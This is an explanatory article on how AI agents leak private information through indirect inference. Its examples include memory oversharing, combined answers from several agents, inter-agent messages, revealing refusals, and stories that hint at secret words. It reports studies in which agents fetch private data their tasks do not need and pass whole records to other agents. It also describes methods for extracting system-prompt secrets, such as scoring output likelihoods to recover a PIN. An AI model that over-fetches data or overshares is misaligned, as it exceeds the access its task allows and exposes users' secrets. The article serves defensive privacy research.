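Huang and colleagues did this with ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks, such as booking a flight or arranging a company dinner. Each person's memory held 27 ordinary statements. For the test runs, the researchers added three records that pointed to one attribute, for example a tax record that listed insulin. For the control runs, they left these records out. A second model read each reply and guessed the sender's private attributes. The leak is

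share guessed with the records − share guessed without them

The researchers excluded cases where the task required the sensitive information. They also searched each reply for the attribute's name and its synonyms, much as a deny list would. Both assistants and people can give a secret away on a bad day, so a case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute. These are the results when the assistants had instructions not to overshare:

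| Assistant | Reply names the attribute | Extra cases where the first guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

A keyword filter would have found nothing to block in GPT-6.1 Sol's replies, but the sensitive records still led to a correct first guess of the attribute in about one case in five. The clues included requests for low-sodium food (high blood pressure), a room away from the lifts (insomnia) and a return before sundown on Friday (Judaism). Without the privacy instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the share of cases that named the attribute from 18.1% to 4.9%, but correct inferences fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

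Filtering the memory for keywords did not help either. When the researchers deleted the names of the conditions from the records but kept details such as the insulin, GPT-6.1 Sol's leak rate with the privacy instruction was 20.6%, almost the same as before. The researchers suggest withholding records the assistant does not need for a task, or having it ask for a fridge without saying what it is for.

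Subtracting the control leaves only the part of the leak that came from the sensitive records. To measure what the whole reply gave away, an operator also needs to test how often the recipient guesses correctly before seeing any reply. Suppose the recipient is right 10% of the time with no reply, 15% with the control replies and 30% with the real replies. The real replies then leak log₂(30/10) = 1.58 bits in total. The sensitive records account for log₂(30/15) = 1 bit, and the other 0.58 bits come from ordinary details such as the user's age or job.

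This only works if the control memory is free of the secret. Huang's team wrote their 27 ordinary statements to be unrelated to any of the sensitive attributes. In a real assistant's memory, a diagnosis also shows up in pharmacy receipts, calendar entries and old searches. If an operator deletes only the medical record, the control replies will also reveal the condition, and the subtraction will understate the leak.

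## Combining harmless answers from several agents

The pieces of a secret may sit with different agents, none of which holds the secret itself. Suppose an online pharmacy runs two agents for its staff. The accounts agent can look up the names behind customer numbers, and the orders agent can look up what each customer number bought:

| Customer number | Name (accounts agent) | Product (orders agent) |
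|---|---|---|
| 4107 | Maya Lind | Sun cream |
| 4108 | Omar Reyes | Blood pressure monitor |
| 4109 | Priya Shah | Toothpaste |
| 4110 | Tom Weller | Plasters |

The protected fact is who bought the blood pressure monitor. A recipient who knows that these four people are customers starts with a 1/4 chance of guessing right. If the orders agent reports that customer 4108 bought the monitor, the chance is still 1/4, because the number could belong to any of the four. The accounts agent's list of names and numbers alone also leaves the chance at 1/4. With both answers, the chance is 1, a leak of 2 bits.

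An operator who tests either agent alone will measure no leak, because the first answer reveals nothing and the second reveals both bits, whichever agent answers first. A pattern filter on the orders agent finds no names to mask, and masking names in the accounts agent's replies stops that agent from doing its job.

The pharmacy could give each agent its own set of customer numbers, so that 4108 in the orders list matches nothing in the accounts list. This causes little trouble unless somebody needs to match the lists, as the person who addresses the parcels does. Someone can also still match them using other details, such as a delivery postcode that appears in both.

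### Can agents recognise a risky combination?

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether language models can prevent this kind of leak. In one of their examples, three agents separately hold names, purchases and insurance claims. Their answers together show that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, which suggests he is worried about his heart. He may have bought them for a parent, but no single agent's answer would have suggested the worry at all.

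The test has 119 invented scenarios. In each, the researchers split the data into tables and gave every agent a different one. Each agent knew what kind of table the others held but not its contents. Some questioners wanted to reach a sensitive conclusion and others a harmless one, such as spotting duplicate insurance claims. Either way, they had to combine answers from several agents.

Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, played the questioner throughout. It received a correct plan of what to ask and whom, so the results do not depend on its skill at devising an attack. The agents used one of three 2025 models and one of these defences:

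- With step-by-step reasoning, an agent thinks through each question using only its own table.
- An agent that models the questioner also knows which combination of facts is risky and what the questioner has asked before. It estimates what the questioner already knows and refuses if the questions seem to be collecting all the pieces.
- With voting, the agents pool their records of questions and answers. Each then votes on whether to answer, and a single vote against is enough to block the reply.

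| Agents' model | Defence | Sensitive attempts blocked | Harmless attempts that succeeded | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Modelling the questioner | 88.8% | 57.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Voting | 86.5% | 70.2% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Modelling the questioner | 96.6% | 52.9% | 74.7% |
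| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Voting | 89.9% | 69.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | Step-by-step reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | Modelling the questioner | 94.2% | 61.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 | Voting | 88.0% | 66.3% | 77.2% |

The balanced score is the average of the two percentages before it. An agent that answers everything would score 50% if the questioner made no mistakes, and so would one that refuses everything, so the 50.0% for Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro means step-by-step reasoning gave no protection. Patil and colleagues count every failure on a sensitive scenario as a block, including the questioner's own mistakes. With Qwen3-32B, the questioner failed in 31.1% of the sensitive scenarios and 31.1% of the harmless ones.

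Modelling the questioner blocked more than voting did, but it lowered success on harmless requests by about 12 points for Qwen3-32B and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Voting did not measurably lower it. In one scenario, the questioner wants to know which employee flew to Honolulu at the company's expense, and needs payment records, names and approvals from three agents. Agents that modelled the questioner refused all three requests. The voting agents released the payment records but refused the other two requests, so the questioner never got a name.

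The pooled records may not be the main reason that voting works. The researchers also had a single agent vote several times and block the reply if any vote was against it. Its balanced score was within four points of the group's for all three models. GPT-5 reached a balanced score of 78.0%, as high as with any other defence, when it had just the list of risky facts and the earlier questions. The same information did not help Qwen3-32B, which blocked 29.8%. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, so a good log may now matter more than an elaborate defence.

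These defences had an advantage most operators lack, because the researchers told the agents in advance which combination was risky. An operator with ten tables would have to work out which of the 1,013 possible combinations of two or more tables reveal a secret. The questioner also used one identity throughout, but a person with two accounts could split the questions between them.

Pooling also creates a risk, because the shared record contains the answers. In the pharmacy, it would put Omar Reyes's name and the monitor in one place, and anyone who can read the record could then match them.

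### Chains of agents

Agents can also combine answers themselves when each one passes its result to the next. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures leakage from such a chain as the mutual information between all the agents' secrets and the final output. Mutual information is the average reduction in Shannon entropy, so its bits are not equivalent to those of the guessing measure used for the pharmacy.

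Suppose one agent checks a mortgage applicant's debts, another checks the medical report, and the lender approves the loan only if both checks pass. The two checks are independent, and each passes half the time. The applicant's employer hears only whether the loan went through. As the two checks fully determine the outcome, the employer learns as many bits about them as there are in the outcome, which is "approved" a quarter of the time:

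¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂ (4/3) = 0.81 bits

The same outcome reveals 0.31 bits about the debt check alone and 0.31 about the medical check alone. A reviewer who examined each agent separately and added the results would get 0.62 bits and miss the other 0.19, which come from how the outcome links the two checks. If the lender declined the loan and the applicant passed the debt check, the applicant must have failed the medical check.

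### What agents tell one another

In the pharmacy, the recipient had to question each agent. Agents that work together also send one another details that nobody requested. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation to the user but had included the patient's complete medical record in its message to the agent that verified the booking.

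They built 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task needs three, and a run counts as a leak if any other field appears. Five models, the newest from late 2024, worked through the scenarios both alone and as a pair in which one agent delegates to the other. This produced 4,979 usable runs:

| Where private data appeared | Share of runs |
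|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent working alone | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places, two agents | 68.9% |

An auditor who read only the final answers would conclude that two agents are safer than one. In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer leaked nothing but the messages or memory did. The auditor would therefore miss 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere. The paper's summary understates the problem by giving 41.7% as the share of violations missed.

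A perfect filter on the final answer would lower the overall leak rate only from 68.9% to 68.8%, because messages or memory leaked in 68.8% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a real output filter on a smaller set of scenarios without attackers. It cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1%, but leaks in messages and memory stayed at 31%. An instruction to protect privacy cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, and leaks in messages and memory only from 31% to 29%.

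The gap between 31% and 68.8% shows how much the leak rate depends on the choice of scenarios. Attacks do not explain the gap, since messages leaked in 69.3% of the main runs without an attacker and 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. Messages leaked more than final answers for all five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.1% against 3.3%) to Mistral Large (96.2% against 47.5%), so this difference is a more reliable finding than the rates themselves.

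Moving a pattern filter onto the internal messages would catch few of these leaks. Agents often paraphrase, such as by writing that a balance exceeds $50,000 instead of giving the exact figure. On 1,000 labelled excerpts, a search for marker strings planted in the data found 8% of leaks, and adding known formats and named entities raised this to 18%. A language model judge found 93% but also flagged 6% of harmless excerpts.

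A stricter prototype did much better because it could check which fields each message was allowed to contain. It masked everything else in messages and memory, and internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4% across 120 scenarios. Task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. When the researchers prevented the agents from sharing any sensitive data, completion dropped to between 35% and 65%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues count it as a leak when one of a company's agents tells another too much, though they accept that nobody outside the company has learned anything yet. They do so because European data-protection law requires organisations to use no more personal data than a task needs, and because logs and memory may later reach someone else. Such sharing also matters for combined answers, because an agent that has received a whole record can answer alone what would otherwise have taken several agents,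 so the separation between them no longer protects anything.

A record can leak to more agents when the group is larger. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* ran 485 scenarios with groups of two to ten agents in different arrangements. The overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to agents added only to enlarge the group rose from zero to as much as 52.2%.

The same study tested a filter that checks who will receive each value. Protected values got through in 96.7% of cases with no filter, 28.3% when the system masked everything sensitive, and 29.3% with the recipient check. The recipient check preserved 94.1% of the disclosures the policy allowed, while masking everything preserved only 20.5%. Nearly all the remaining leaks were text the detector had failed to recognise.

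This is a large improvement for single values, but it would not help the pharmacy. If a staff member is cleared to see both names and orders, the filter passes both answers. To catch the combination, it would need a record of what that person already has.

### What an agent collects without saying

Even a single agent can gather all the pieces if it has access to them. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a shop's agent has to report a customer's loyalty points and delivery status. The agent also opens the list of items, which includes prenatal vitamins, maternity clothing and baby furniture. It can then work out that the customer is probably pregnant, whether or not it mentions this in its answer.

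The benchmark has 1,182 cases in which the agent could finish the task without fetching anything extra. For example, a tool that returns a patient's two test results on request will also return the whole record, including the home address, if the agent asks for all fields. After the agent answered, the researchers switched off its tools and asked one more question aimed at the protected fact:

| Share of all cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.1 |
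|---|---|---|
| Agent fetched private data it did not need | 52.0% | 20.6% |
| Its answer revealed a protected fact | 23.1% | 5.9% |
| Its reply to the follow-up question revealed one | 57.5% | 25.4% |

The follow-up figures include some cases in which the agent revealed a protected fact without having fetched anything it shouldn't have, perhaps by guessing. In the cases where it had fetched too much, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away a protected fact in about 35% of its answers and 88% of its replies to the follow-up. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 21% and 79%. The follow-up question is a worst case, because few real recipients would know exactly what to ask, but another agent working on a related task might well ask it for ordinary reasons.

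The other eight models over-fetched in 7% to 48% of cases, and those that completed more tasks tended to over-fetch more. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-fetched less than half as often, so a model can complete many tasks without over-fetching as much. A system prompt that listed the protected categories lowered GPT-5.1's rate from 20.6% to 11.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.2% to 36.5%. All ten models are well behind current ones.

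Zhang and colleagues recommend tools that return only the fields a task needs. At the pharmacy, no agent could then open both lists unless its task required matching them. A person could still ask both agents.

### Coordination between publishers

Hospitals that publish patient records have the same problem. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an example in which two hospitals in one city each publish a k-anonymous table of their patients. Alice's employer knows her age and ZIP code and knows that she visited both hospitals. Her details match four rows in the first table, which list three different conditions, and six rows in the second, which list four. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both sets of rows, so the employer learns that she has it.

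Each hospital had followed k-anonymity, and neither table alone gives the employer better than even odds of guessing any diagnosis. Ganta and colleagues ran this attack on two census databases and found that l-diversity and t-closeness were also vulnerable to it. Those methods also publish the sensitive values exactly and often let a reader work out which group a person is in.

A statistical office that makes every table from its own file is better placed than either hospital. It can keep a register of what it has released, work out which tables cover the same people, and change or withhold a new table before anybody sees it. Its tables are public, so it can assume every reader has all of them and need not track who has read what. Methods for checking a new release against an organisation's earlier ones existed by 2008, but as Ganta and colleagues point out, they work only if the checking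 program has information about the other releases.

A single publisher can coordinate its releases but may still fail to. The US Census Bureau produced all of its 2010 tables itself, yet for blocks housing a total of 97 million people, the combined tables were consistent with only one possible set of resident records.

A company can create similar conditions for its own agents because it controls all of them, can log every answer in one place, and can make an agent refuse. The log has to do more than a statistical office's register, because an agent gives its answers privately. The company must either record who received each answer or assume, as for totals from one database, that all its staff share the answers they receive. Under that assumption, once the orders agent has told anyone what customer 4108 bought, the accounts agent can never again reveal the name that goes with that number.

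Most of these conditions fail when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose the pharmacy's agent reports that a parcel containing a blood pressure monitor left at 9:40, and a courier firm's agent reports who received the 9:40 parcel. Lahjouji and Colaco note that each organisation sees only its own side of such an exchange. The hospitals could have looked up each other's published tables, but the courier cannot look up what the pharmacy's agent told somebody in a private conversation. If the two firms shared their logs, the pharmacy would be sending its customers' purchases to the courier. Neither firm can make the other's agent refuse. The defences that Patil and colleagues tested relied on a known list of risky combinations, and nobody here could write one.

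Differential privacy works without any of this coordination, because the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the hospitals' losses, even if neither knows that the other has published anything. If each hospital's loss is 1, an employer who is 50% sure of a diagnosis can become at most 88% sure. But each hospital can limit only its own share of the loss. If ten organisations each published a patient's data with a loss of 1, the total could reach 10 without anyone tracking it. Differential privacy also can't help with the parcel, because the courier's agent has to give the right name.

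Lahjouji and Colaco also describe sticky policies, which attach conditions of use to data and travel with it between organisations. The pharmacy could send its answer on condition that nobody matches it to a name. Software at the courier firm could enforce this, but the person who asked both agents has the two answers on a screen and can match them without software.

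## Refusals, actions and unrelated answers that depend on a secret

An agent can refuse a question and still give away the answer, because the person asking can work out why it refused. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed this with a database that audits each query before answering it.

A user asks for the largest of three people's values, and the program answers 9. The user then asks for the largest of the first two. If the answer were lower, such as 7, it would reveal that the third person has the 9, so the program refuses. If one of the first two had the 9, the program would answer 9 again, because that would not reveal anyone's value. A user who knows how the program works can therefore tell from the refusal that the third person has the 9.

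The refusal contains no number for a filter to match. If each of the three people was equally likely to have the 9, the refusal raises the chance of correctly guessing who has it from 1/3 to 1, a leak of 1.58 bits.

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give two more examples that Nissim devised. In one, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15, and the database then refuses to give the largest. The largest must be at least 5, and any value above 5 would leave several possibilities for the other two. Only an answer of 5 would reveal all three numbers, so the user can infer from the refusal that all three are 5.

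The other example concerns numbers between 0 and 100, such as test scores. The program refuses any answer that would narrow a score to a range of one point. A user asks for the sum of Ana's and Ben's scores, and the program refuses. Only a sum of at most 1 or at least 199 would reveal that much, so Ana and Ben either both scored at most 1 or both scored at least 99. The user then asks for the sum of Ben's and Chloe's scores, and the program answers 50. Ben can't have scored 99 or more, so he and Ana both scored at most 1, and Chloe scored between 49 and 50. The program gave the second answer because it checked that answer against its earlier answers but not against its earlier refusal.

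### Refusals the asker could predict

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed that auditing should be simulatable, meaning that another program could make the same decisions using only the questions and the earlier answers. The user already has both, so they could predict every refusal and would learn nothing from it.

To meet this condition after the answer 9, the program must consider every set of values that fits the answers so far. For one such set, 4, 7 and 9, the next answer would reveal the third value, so the program refuses the question whatever the true values are. The user's chance of guessing who has the 9 stays at 1/3, but the program also refuses when it could have answered without revealing anyone's value.

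The audit expert for pay totals already meets the condition, because it doesn't use the salaries to decide. Yes/no facts are harder, because a count of union members might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it is a member. An auditor that refused whenever this was possible would refuse every count. One that checked the real count first could answer most questions, but its refusals would reveal the groups in which everyone had the same answer.

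*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes that the program instead work out everything each refusal reveals and take it into account when answering later questions. Such a program would not have given the sum of 50 in the test-score example. In the example with the 9, the refusal alone discloses the value, so the program would have to work out what a refusal would reveal before refusing.

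### Declining to discuss one patient

The same problem arises when a clinic forbids its agent from discussing patients with HIV. A staff member asks when each of eight patients has their next appointment, and the agent gives seven dates and declines the eighth request. An output filter would find no diagnosis in the replies. But someone who knows the rule, and that one of the eight has HIV, can now identify the patient with certainty, up from a 1/8 chance of guessing correctly, which is a leak of 3 bits. Refusing without a reason wouldn't help, since the agent would still treat one patient differently.

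A simulatable rule would have the agent refuse only for reasons that the asker could have checked. For example, it could decline to discuss anyone who isn't on the asker's own list of patients. Software can apply this rule before the agent opens a record, so the diagnosis can't affect the decision. The refusal also has to be the same for people who have never attended the clinic. Otherwise, "I can't discuss this patient" confirms that the person is a patient there. But staff with a good reason to ask about a colleague's patient need another way to get an answer.

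Language models sometimes single out a secret without any such rule. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), some models repeated a list of harmless strings but left out the one that overlapped with their secret, and explained why.

A refusal can even state the secret outright. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which a user tried to extract a protected value that was in the text the model was working from. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals. A deny list containing the value would catch most such answers, but the user may notice that the filter blocked something.

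### What a visible block reveals

A block that the user can see also reveals information. Suppose a company has put "Heron", the code name of an unannounced product, on its deny list. A user who has heard that the name is a common bird asks the agent to repeat a list of twenty birds, and the filter masks one. The filter has worked as the company intended, but if the user thought all twenty were equally likely, the chance of guessing the name has risen from 1/20 to 1, a leak of 4.3 bits.

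A filter for a public format is safer in this respect. If a user types in a ten-digit number and the filter masks it because the last digit is a valid NHS checksum, the user learns nothing they couldn't have worked out with the same arithmetic. With a deny list of secrets, the user can't predict a match without already knowing the secret, so every match reveals something.

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) demonstrated this problem with system prompts, the hidden instructions companies give to a model, and proposed a way to hide the block. In the demonstration, the system prompt limits an email assistant to 100 words. A user tells the assistant to repeat a sentence that states a word limit, and tries different limits between 20 and 200. If the service returns nothing whenever it detects a leak, it blocks the sentence only when the stated limit is close to 100.

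PromptKeeper replaces suspect replies instead of blocking them. It calculates how probable the model's reply is under the secret prompt, averaged over the reply, and compares the result with typical values for replies written with and without that prompt. If the reply seems to reveal the prompt, PromptKeeper discards it and has the model answer again under a dummy prompt of the same length and language that contains only general instructions. In the demonstration, the assistant then repeated the sentence regardless of the limit stated in it, so the user could not tell which guess was right.

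The researchers also tested PromptKeeper on 79 real system prompts with two small models, measuring how similar the attacker's text was to the secret prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, direct attacks scored 91.0 without a defence and 73.1 with PromptKeeper, about the same as the 73.2 for a model with no system prompt. When the attacker reconstructed the prompt from answers to ordinary questions, PromptKeeper reduced the score only from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 for a model with no system prompt.

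PromptKeeper is not simulatable, because whether it replaces a reply depends on the secret prompt. The user can't predict a replacement, so the protection works only if the user can't detect one either. Jiang and colleagues argue that replacements are indistinguishable from ordinary replies, and the word-limit test supports this but doesn't prove it. They also acknowledge that a replacement may follow the company's instructions less closely, which could reveal the replacement. For example, if the secret prompt also tells the assistant to end every email with the company's slogan, a replacement email may lack the slogan, and a user who notices can infer that the guess was close.

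An operator could make the decision simulatable by basing it only on the request, for instance by using the dummy prompt for every request to repeat text. The assistant would then ignore the company's instructions on all those requests, including harmless ones.

### Stories that hint at a secret word

A secret can also affect answers on other subjects. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word, but a model whose word was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

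The researchers then gave the same model two stories written with different secret words and asked which one went with a particular word. Guessing would be right half the time. They also had the model try to name the secret word from a single story, with up to 20 guesses. In some runs, they gave the writer a stronger instruction to avoid any themes or images associated with the word:

| Model | Right story, told not to reveal the word | Right story, told to avoid related themes | Word named, told not to reveal it |
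|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

At 78.1%, one story leaks log₂(78.1/50) = 0.64 bits. The stronger instruction made most models overcompensate. One that was hiding "patience" wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car. The reader then usually picked the wrong story. Someone who knew about the instruction could therefore reverse the reader's choice and be right 75% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91% for GPT-5.4. The instruction did make the word much harder to name. Across seven models, correct guesses fell from 45 to 2 out of 210.

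Larger models tended to leak more. Stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters revealed nothing about the secret, but the reader matched stories by a 70-billion-parameter version to the secret 84% of the time. Short jokes didn't leak, because several models told the same joke whatever the secret was. Claude Opus 4.6 told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

### A PIN in lists of random numbers

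A second model that judges each message might notice the lighthouse in the story. A list of random numbers can also depend on a secret, but it has no theme for the model to notice. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked it for ten random even numbers.

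A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. These probabilities depend on all the text the model is working from, so the PIN slightly changes them even when the user asks for something else. An observer who has a copy of the model can insert each possible PIN into the same prompt and calculate how probable the observed list would have been. For a candidate PIN s and a list of T tokens, the score is

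(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | prompt containing s, earlier tokens)

The observer adds up each PIN's scores across all available lists and chooses the PIN with the highest total. Nobody asked the model to encode the PIN in its numbers, so this is a separate problem from deliberately hidden messages.

In the test on single lists, the observer had to decide which of four PINs was in the prompt, or whether the prompt had no PIN. The researchers generated 50 lists for each of these five conditions. The observer was right for 193 of the 250 lists (77.2%), compared with 20% for guessing, so each list leaked log₂(77.2/20) = 1.95 bits on average.

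About 2% of the lists contained the PIN itself. The researchers removed these and any list that contained the PIN's digits in a different order or a number that differed from it by one digit. Accuracy was still above 73%, so even a filter that knew the PIN and blocked near-copies would hardly have reduced the leak.

When any of the 10,000 possible PINs could be the right one, the observer needed more lists. In a trial with 12 PINs, the observer couldn't identify any from three lists, but identified half from 20. The main test used about 20 lists for each of 50 new PINs, with all near-copies removed. The observer's first choice was right for 24 PINs, and the right PIN was in the top five for 36. A 48% success rate, compared with 0.01% for guessing, is a leak of 12.2 bits out of a possible 13.3.

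Stricter instructions reduced the leak but did not stop it. In another run of the single-list test, accuracy was 79.2% with the original instruction, 60.0% when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, and 44.0% when the prompt warned that someone would check the output for leaks.

This attack has demanding requirements:

- The observer needs the model's weights, which the providers of most leading commercial models keep private, and must know the prompt or a close approximation of it.
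- The method works much less well on some models. The researchers recovered 1 of 6 PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of 6 from OLMo-2-7B. Using either of these models to score Qwen's lists was also much less accurate than using Qwen itself.
- The answers have to vary. When the user asked for numbers between 1 and 10, the lists were almost the same whatever the PIN was, and accuracy was 20.0%, no better than guessing.

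The tests covered only small models, four-digit PINs and numeric answers, so it is unknown how much a larger model would leak when writing ordinary text.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried adding noise to the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. They did this for the 22 tokens that Qwen uses to write numbers. To measure the cost, they used perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. For comparison, they measured the cost of adding noise to every token too:

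| | No noise | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINs recovered, noise on number tokens | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Perplexity, noise on number tokens | 8.30 | 8.80 | 10.27 |
| Perplexity, noise on all tokens | 8.30 | 19.3 | 252 |

Adding noise to the number tokens had a much smaller downside, but its benefit is uncertain. Six PINs is a small sample, and the recovery test without noise used a more precise version of the model's weights than the tests with noise. The researchers therefore don't conclude that the noise caused the fall in recovery. Unlike the Laplace mechanism, this noise has no calculated limit on the leak.

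Keeping the PIN out of the prompt is more reliable. An agent doesn't need a PIN to write random numbers, and ordinary software can check a PIN without showing it to the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend separating credentials and sensitive records from the text a model uses to write visible answers.

### Choosing which links to open

An agent that browses the web also reveals information through the links it opens. An agent investigating why flu can be severe in children is more likely to open a link about immune responses than one about hospital budgets. A website that offers both links can record which one the agent opens. A choice among four links can reveal up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a series of choices can reveal much more.

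In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built websites that infer an agent's private context from such choices. They tested four agents, each with three language models, on 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and on conversations based on 26 user profiles. They scored the inferences with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. F1 was 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for facts about the users, such as location or employment status.

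The score of 0.89 covers only the 94% of attempts in which an agent made choices the website could interpret. The researchers had also put links to their websites on pages agents had opened in earlier runs, and a real attacker might have trouble getting links onto the right pages. The results show how much a website's operator can learn once an agent arrives, but not how often agents would reach such a website in practice.

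Four existing defences changed the F1 scores by at most 0.03. They included a filter on what enters and leaves the agent's tools and a form of information-flow control, which tracks sensitive data and restricts where it can go. These defences had little to block, because the agent's choice of web page depends on private data but the request for the page need not contain any.

Liang and colleagues proposed a remedy that resembles simulatable auditing. The agent downloads a fixed amount of material without using the private context to select it, then chooses what to read from its own copy. The website's operator can observe the downloads but not what the agent chooses to read. This lowered F1 to 0.39 for both questions and profiles. Some of the remaining score may come from facts common to many users, which the operator could guess without observing an agent.

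The agent has to download pages it won't use, but the method needs no extra work from the language model. It works better for reading than for actions that have to depend on the user, such as ordering a particular medicine, because the agent can't hide the choice from the pharmacy by ordering every medicine it sells.

### Changing only the secret

An operator can test whether a refusal, list or page request depends on a secret by changing the secret, keeping everything else the same and checking whether a recipient could notice a difference. Noninterference requires this comparison between runs. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they removed sensitive records from an assistant's memory. Replacing one secret with another also shows whether a recipient can tell which of the two the agent holds.

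*TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 720 pairs of invented cases for a test of this kind. The models choose a category from a list and return a probability for each category, sometimes with a separate confidence score. In one example, a dispatcher is allowed to know that a parcel is late but not why. Both cases have the same public details and the same right category, "delay", but the private evidence given to the model points to a missed transfer in one case and a sorting backlog in the other.

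Suppose the model gives "delay" a probability of 0.93 for the missed transfer and 0.81 for the backlog. It chooses the same category both times, but a dispatcher who has seen similar cases could use the probability to guess the cause. The researchers trained programs to do this, then tested them on new pairs. The programs knew the right category and the two possible causes:

| What the recipient sees | Cause guessed correctly, range across nine models |
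|---|---|
| No output | 50% |
| Chosen category | 51.0–57.6% |
| Category, probabilities and any confidence score | 62.9–75.4% |

At the top of this range, the full output leaks log₂(75.4/50) = 0.59 bits. The category alone may leak a little because a model misclassifies cases with one cause more often than cases with the other.

In a test of refusals, the models had to choose between 16 possible causes and the option "withhold", with instructions to withhold if the recipient wasn't allowed to know the cause. A model called Sage withheld in 99% of cases but still returned a probability for each cause. In about 98% of the cases where it withheld, the true cause had the highest probability. An operator who checked only the chosen option would have concluded that Sage almost always kept the secret.

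Removing the probabilities would also remove information that other software can use to decide when a case needs human review. In all 27 combinations of model and task, the full output led to lower-cost decisions than the category alone. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the probabilities with standard values that would trigger the same actions in that software. Correct guesses of the cause fell from 68.8% to 58.7%, from 62.2% to 51.0% and from 76.4% to 51.7% for the three models they tested. Costs did not change in the 18 workflows that the researchers had specified, but a new workflow might need the detail that the replacement removes.

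An operator who wants to test an agent this way should compare everything a recipient can observe, including refusals and page requests. The operator needs many runs with each secret, because an agent may word its answer differently each time even when nothing has changed. The operator also needs a person or model to try to tell which secret the agent had in each run.

If the reader is right in 60 of 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the result barely rules out guessing. Detecting an accuracy of 52% takes about 2,500 runs. Passing the test shows only that this reader could not tell these particular secrets apart. A leak too small to show up in 100 runs can still matter if the recipient can collect many answers, as the observer did with the lists of random numbers.

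## Human review before release: secure research environments

Statistical offices and health services have staff review some releases rather than leaving them all to software. Outside researchers who need individual records usually have to log in to a secure environment, where they can analyse the records but can't download or copy anything out. To publish a table or graph, they submit it to staff, who check it and either release it or send it back. In Britain, this kind of environment is called a trusted research environment. One of the largest belongs to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). ONS's *The future of the Secure Research Service* reported around 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,500 of whom were working on projects at any one time.

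An agent's operator could copy secure research environments by letting the agent work freely on the records and having a person check every output before it is released.

### The Five Safes

Checking the output is only one of five protections, known together as the Five Safes. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe them:

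- Safe projects: the research has approval and uses the data appropriately.
- Safe people: the researchers have training and authorisation.
- Safe data: the researchers get only the data they need, without names.
- Safe settings: the environment prevents unauthorised use, and data can enter or leave only through approved channels.
- Safe outputs: staff screen the results for disclosure before releasing them.

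A pattern filter can do part of the work of checking outputs, but it has no information about who made a table, for which project or from which records. A human checker can find this out before the table is released.

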